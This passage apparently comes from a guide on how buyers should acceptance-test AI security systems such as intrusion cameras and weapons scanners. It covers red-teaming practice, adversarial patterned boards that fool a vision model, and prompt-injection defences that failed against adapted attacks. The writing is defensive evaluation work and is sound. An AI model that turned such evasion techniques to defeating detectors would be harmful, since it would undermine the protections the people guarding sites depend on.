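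These habits have drawbacks. Three pilots went around again, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to delay flights. A pilot who treats each false warning as a separate fault may also switch off a system that is still needed. According to the aviation news report *Pilots Ill-equipped for Cockpit Cyberattacks, Says Oxford Team* (AIN, 2020), the researchers concluded that training in handling faults often doesn't fully prepare pilots to recognise and manage attacks, and they called for specific training.

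NIST's advice on morphs follows the same approach. When software that compares a passport photograph with a live one raises an alarm, Ngan and Grother don't leave the officer to stare at the passport and decide. They suggest these checks, among others:

1. Send the traveller to a second inspection, if possible.
2. Look for visible flaws, then compare lasting features such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears.
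3. Take a new, good-quality photograph of the traveller.
4. Use face-recognition software to compare the passport photograph with both live photographs, and the live photographs with each other.

If the live photographs match each other well but neither matches the passport photograph as closely as it should, the passport photograph may be a morph. Age, injury or surgery can produce the same result, so the officer still has to use judgement. Ngan and Grother recommend also checking fingerprints or iris images if the passport holds them, because officials usually collect those in person.

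Better still, an agency can take applicants' passport photographs itself, so that they can't submit a morph. NIST also recommends training staff to recognise the threat, interpret the software's results and verify the person's identity. It refers government agencies to a course from the Norwegian ID Centre but gives no figures on how well the course works.

Cross-checking also raises the base rate of attacks among the inputs the operator examines. Suppose the camera and the fence sensor disagree on 100 of the 10,000 inputs, and the one attack is among those 100. If the operator examines only these cases, with the same 70 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false alarm rate, there will be about five false alarms instead of 500, or an average of about seven for each attack detected. The operator also has time to examine 100 cases properly. An attack that fools both devices will still get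 through.

The second source must be easy to read. A trusted photograph helped the ID professionals only modestly, because unfamiliar faces are hard to compare. A sight glass is easier to read, because anyone can see whether the water is at two metres or three.

### Checking whether a course works

A buyer can use a control group, as the phishing trial did. Suppose the power company has 40 guards and trains 20 of them, chosen at random. Each guard then faces one simulated intruder whom the camera misses. Fourteen of the trained guards respond correctly, compared with ten of the untrained guards.

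The difference between 50 and 70 per cent is weak evidence that the training helped. If the same 24 guards would have succeeded regardless of training, chance would put at least 14 of them in the trained group about one time in six. The company should repeat the exercise with several different intrusions, or pool its results with other sites, before it relies on the figure. It can train the other 20 guards afterwards.

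The rules of the water-plant drill also apply here, including mixing ordinary footage with the attacks and counting false alarms. Repeating the test unannounced a few months later will show how much of the training operators have retained.

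## Accepting, rejecting and retesting

By now the power company has the camera's test results and some idea of how its guards respond when the camera misses someone. It can:

- accept the camera as delivered
- accept it with limits on when, where or for what purpose guards may rely on it
- send it back for the vendor to fix and submit again
- reject it and use a non-AI method, such as a fence sensor or patrols

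CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure companies to ask, before buying AI, whether an established technology would meet their needs. The question is worth asking again after a failed test, when the company knows more about what the AI would cost to fix. The agencies also say that language models should almost never make safety decisions in operational technology.

A buyer can reject a system only if it can afford to. In March 2022, a school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on AI weapons scanners from Evolv for 13 schools. That October, a student at one of the schools stabbed another with a knife more than nine inches long. According to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, the district replaced that school's scanners with metal detectors but kept the others because it couldn't afford to get rid of them. A buyer can avoid this by holding back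 much of the price until the system passes.

### A camera that meets its floor but fails one attack

In this invented example, the camera detects all 299 ordinary walkers and everyone who crawls, hides behind plain cardboard or shines a torch. But 90 of the 300 intruders who use a printed board get past it. All 90 do so in the daytime, when there are 150 attempts, so the daytime success rate is 60 per cent. At night the camera switches to infrared, which doesn't pick up the printed pattern. The camera fails because, under the claim, less than 1 per cent of intruders should get past it with any attack method.

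The vendor could retrain the model on pictures of the board. The new model might recognise that board but miss a different one, so the testers would have to design new boards against it and complete 299 clean attempts with the best of them. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to verify any improvement by testing, not assume it from the training method. The testers should also repeat the tests the camera had passed, because retraining can make a model worse at something else. At three minutes each, 299 attempts with each of four methods take about 60 hours, and the tests with ordinary walkers take another 15.

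A second sensor could also raise the alarm. A fence sensor that misses one intruder in ten would cut intruders' daytime success rate from 60 to 6 per cent, which is still far above the limit. To meet the limit, the sensor would have to miss fewer than one in 60 of the people who get past the camera. It also reacts only when someone touches the fence, while the claim requires an alarm in the strip outside, so the company would have to show that guards can still arrive in time. A thermal camera would cover the strip, but a board blocks body heat too. Whichever sensor the company chooses, it would need to test both devices together, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that the misses are unrelated. It would need 299 clean daytime attempts against the pair and a new count of false alarms.

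The 150 clean attempts at night aren't enough to justify restricting the camera to night use, because they only bring the upper bound down to 2 per cent. The company also singled out the night attempts after seeing the results, and one part of a test can look good by chance. It would need 299 new attempts at night, using boards redesigned for infrared, and a separate trial at dusk, when the camera changes modes. The camera could stay on by day, as long as guards didn't assume the strip was empty when it raised no alarm.

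The company could instead rely on guards to watch the daytime video. A large patterned board is easy to see, but only if the guards are looking. Like the fence sensor, they would have to miss fewer than one in 60 of the intruders who get past the camera. Trained people missed a far larger share of altered medical images and passport photographs, though those fakes were harder to spot. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the guards meet the limit, the company would need 179 unannounced drills without a miss, which would take more than three years at one a week.

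On these figures, the company should probably accept the camera for night use if it passes the new trial, patrol by day, and let the vendor submit a retrained model later. If the company can't pay for daytime patrols, it should reject the camera and look for a sensor that works all day.

### What the test report must contain

The manager who approves the purchase may not have watched the tests, and an auditor may ask about them years later. To let an outsider check the decision, the report should include:

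- the exact system tested, with its software version, settings, and any parts or online services from other suppliers
- the claim and pass mark, and the date on which the parties fixed them
- the number of attempts and successes for each attack, including runs the testers abandoned
- the attacks they left out, with reasons, and anything they couldn't inspect
- the time, money and expertise they had
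- who chose and paid the testers, whether they had helped build the system, and who could edit the report
- every unresolved failure, with the name of the person responsible for dealing with it

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend most of these items. They also say that if testers run fewer tests because they lack resources, the conclusion should cover only what they assessed. Testers have not always reported this much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises, most of them run by AI companies on their own models. Only three shared specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave its full cost. Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify any significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

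A tester's ties to the vendor can affect what the buyer gets to read. In *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, IPVM, a research firm that has publicly criticised Evolv, says that Evolv paid for a test of its scanner by a University of Southern Mississippi centre, set the criteria and edited the report, then called it "fully independent". IPVM also reports that the public version gave the scanner an average score of 2.84 out of 3, while a private version contained several failures. According to WCNC Charlotte, the private report showed that the scanner detected almost every gun but missed about four in ten knives. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case in which it alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners to schools and other venues (StateScoop, *AI weapon-detection firm ‘deceptively’ advertised to schools, venues, says FTC*, 2024).

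Vendors often pay for tests of their own products, and this doesn't make the results false. FIDO's laboratories also test products for vendors, but they follow published rules and the vendor doesn't set the pass mark. A buyer has more reason to worry when the vendor can choose the criteria or remove results.

Vendors have a good reason to keep some details secret. Evolv's chief executive argued in a blog post that public marketing shouldn't help "bad actors", and said the company told its customers about the scanner's limitations. The power company can put the design of the successful board in a restricted annex and still state in the main report that the board worked in 60 per cent of daytime attempts. It should also keep video of every attempt, so that a second person can score a sample and check whether the two scorers agree on what counts as an alarm.

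### When to switch to the fallback

A camera can get worse after the company accepts it, as some airport scanners did, so the company should decide in advance when guards must stop relying on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC leave each company to set the thresholds.

Suppose an employee walks across the strip 20 times a month, and the company switches to patrols if the camera misses two or more of these walks. A camera that still detects 99 per cent of walkers would trigger the switch by chance in 1.7 per cent of months, or about once in five years. If its detection rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the chance of triggering the switch within a month is 93 per cent. If the rate has fallen only to 95 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent. More walks would help, but they would take more staff time.

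These walks don't reveal attacks, because a camera that misses someone with a patterned board may still detect every ordinary walker. The company needs another rule for attacks, such as switching to patrols after any intrusion that didn't set off an alarm, or when nobody can explain why the fence sensor and the camera disagree.

The company also needs the incident response plan that the agencies recommend. They advise companies to keep a record of the system's known good state, restore it from a backup when necessary, and log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. For the camera, the plan might be:

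1. The guard on duty sends a patrol and stops relying on the camera.
2. The security team saves the video, logs and software version before anyone restarts the system.
3. A named employee tells the vendor and any other sites that use the same camera.
4. Testers try to reproduce the miss.
5. A named manager decides whether the camera can return to service.

The contract should give the company the power to take the first step. The agencies recommend that contracts specify when AI features can be switched off and let the company running the plant, not the vendor, control the switch. They don't say which employee should have that authority.

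Companies can easily leave this unsettled. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with officials, researchers and people from five infrastructure sectors, where one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another. A guard who finds a hole in the fence at three in the morning can't wait for them to decide. It seems safest to let anyone on duty switch to the fallback, but to require the named manager's approval to switch back. Unnecessary switches will waste some patrol hours, and the manager should review them in case someone is triggering them deliberately.

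### What ends an acceptance

The company accepted one version of the camera, at one site, after testing it against the attacks known at the time. If any of these changes, at least part of the acceptance no longer applies:

| Change | Results that still count | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model or changes the alarm setting | Tests of the lens, wiring and guards' alarm | Replay recorded attempts, check false alarms, then search for new attacks and try the best one at the fence |
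| The company installs a different image sensor | Tests of the alarm unit and the guards' response | The detection and attack trials, because old recordings don't show what the new sensor would see |
| The site changes, for example with a new lamp or building | Software tests of the model | Ordinary walks, false alarms, and the strongest attacks in the new light and at the new distances |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Tests against older attacks | The new attack, adapted to this camera |

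Changes to the model are the easiest to miss, because a vendor may update it remotely without telling anyone. The contract should forbid updates without notice and let the company return to the version it accepted. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend new assessments at planned intervals and after failures. However, one practitioner they surveyed warned against reassessing after every minor change. A company that required this might put off useful security updates to avoid the work.

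### Retesting without repeating everything

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has a procedure for this. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), written for the bodies that issue the certificates, sets out three routes:

- *Maintenance* is for minor changes. The developer analyses how the change affects security, and if the certifying body agrees that the effect is minor, the existing certificate also covers the new version.
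- *Re-evaluation* is for major changes. Independent evaluators test the changed product, reuse earlier results where they can, and the certifying body issues a new certificate.
- *Re-assessment* is for a product that hasn't changed when the known attacks have. Evaluators mostly repeat only the search for vulnerabilities, including any necessary attempts to break in.

CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. A vendor could truthfully say that its certificate covers this year's software even if no evaluator has tested that software against any attack published in the past five years. Buyers should ask for the dates of both the certificate and the last vulnerability test.

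The procedure also assumes that the certifying body can trust the developer's evidence. But a vendor wants its changes to count as minor so that it doesn't have to pay for a new evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives examples of minor and major changes for smart cards, and a buyer could write a similar list into a contract for a learned model. Correcting a spelling mistake on the guard's screen would be minor. Retraining should count as major, even if the vendor added only a few pictures, because it can change how the model responds to any input.

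The company doesn't have to repeat most of the work after retraining. If it recorded the video from about 1,200 earlier attack attempts, it can replay all of it through the new model overnight. If the new model misses an attack that the old one caught, the update has made something worse. Having no misses is a good sign, but the recorded attacks targeted the old model, so the testers still have to look for new attacks. They also shouldn't share the recordings with the vendor, which might train the model on them.

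### Criticisms of acceptance testing

A known test is useful because it rules out products that can't pass it, and the record of real attacks suggests that many attackers use simple, familiar tricks. But critics object that developers can fit a product to a known test. The prompt-injection defences that stopped fixed attacks and then failed against adapted ones are good evidence that such a test can mislead, whether or not developers aimed at it. A buyer can measure how much a product has been fitted to a test by trying some published attacks and some new ones of similar difficulty. If the product stops 99 per cent of the published attacks but only 60 per cent of the new ones, the vendor has probably fitted it to the published test.

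A pass can also make people too confident. Evolv's public score would have reassured a school that knew nothing about the knives. Trials in normal service can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's *Evolv Technology* page lists a month-long trial of AI weapons scanners in the New York subway in 2024 that produced 118 false alarms and found no guns. The result is useful for judging false alarms, but no one can work out the miss rate without knowing how many guns went through the scanners.

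Yet the same scanner provides the best evidence that a small test can be worth doing. According to the BBC, Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs, which is ten misses. If the scanner detected 99 per cent of these knives, the chance of ten or more misses would be below one in a trillion. The 24 walk-throughs, which might take a morning, were therefore enough to rule out a high detection rate for those knives. The BBC asked Evolv whether it had told schools about the result, and the company didn't answer.

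It is harder to say how much a pass changes the guards' behaviour after the purchase. The company could find out by telling half of them that the camera had passed and the other half only what it could and couldn't detect, then comparing how often each group checked the video.

The most serious criticism is that testing can become *security theatre*, which reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and regulators come close to this when they present red teaming as an answer to every risk. All six exercises they examined found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Conflicts of interest may stop teams inside a company from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and outside teams often lack the power to block one. Testers with little time also tended to repeat attacks that worked easily and leave harder ones untried.

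However, each exercise also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The sample is small, limited to what organisations chose to publish, and too old to show how developers act now. Fixing a problem and then releasing the model can also be a reasonable response, although Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

A buyer is in a stronger position than an outside red team because it can refuse to pay. To keep the test from becoming a formality, the buyer should write down beforehand which results would lead it to reject the product. If nobody can name such a result, the test is not worth paying for. Records of how often acceptance tests led buyers to reject, restrict or repair a system would help settle whether the tests are more than a formality, but vendors and buyers have little reason to publish them.

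Smaller utilities may be unable to run these tests. Crichton and colleagues conclude that differences in resources strongly affect how well infrastructure companies can manage AI risks. This is the view of a Microsoft-funded workshop, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a rural water company with six employees won't have a specialist in adversarial attacks. There is no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*. RAND Europe's current project with the UK AI Security Institute includes studying how prepared organisations are to recover from AI failures, which could show where help is most needed.

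Crichton and colleagues recommend mutual assistance, such as sharing staff during emergencies and vetting products together. Ten utilities that want the same camera could hire two specialists for ten days and split the cost, so each would pay for two days of one specialist's work. Each utility would still have to test the camera at its own site, with its own lighting and alarm.

Even a utility that can't find partners can make a few attempts. A disguise that works 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. One success would be enough to send the camera back, although ten failures would be far too few to count as a pass.
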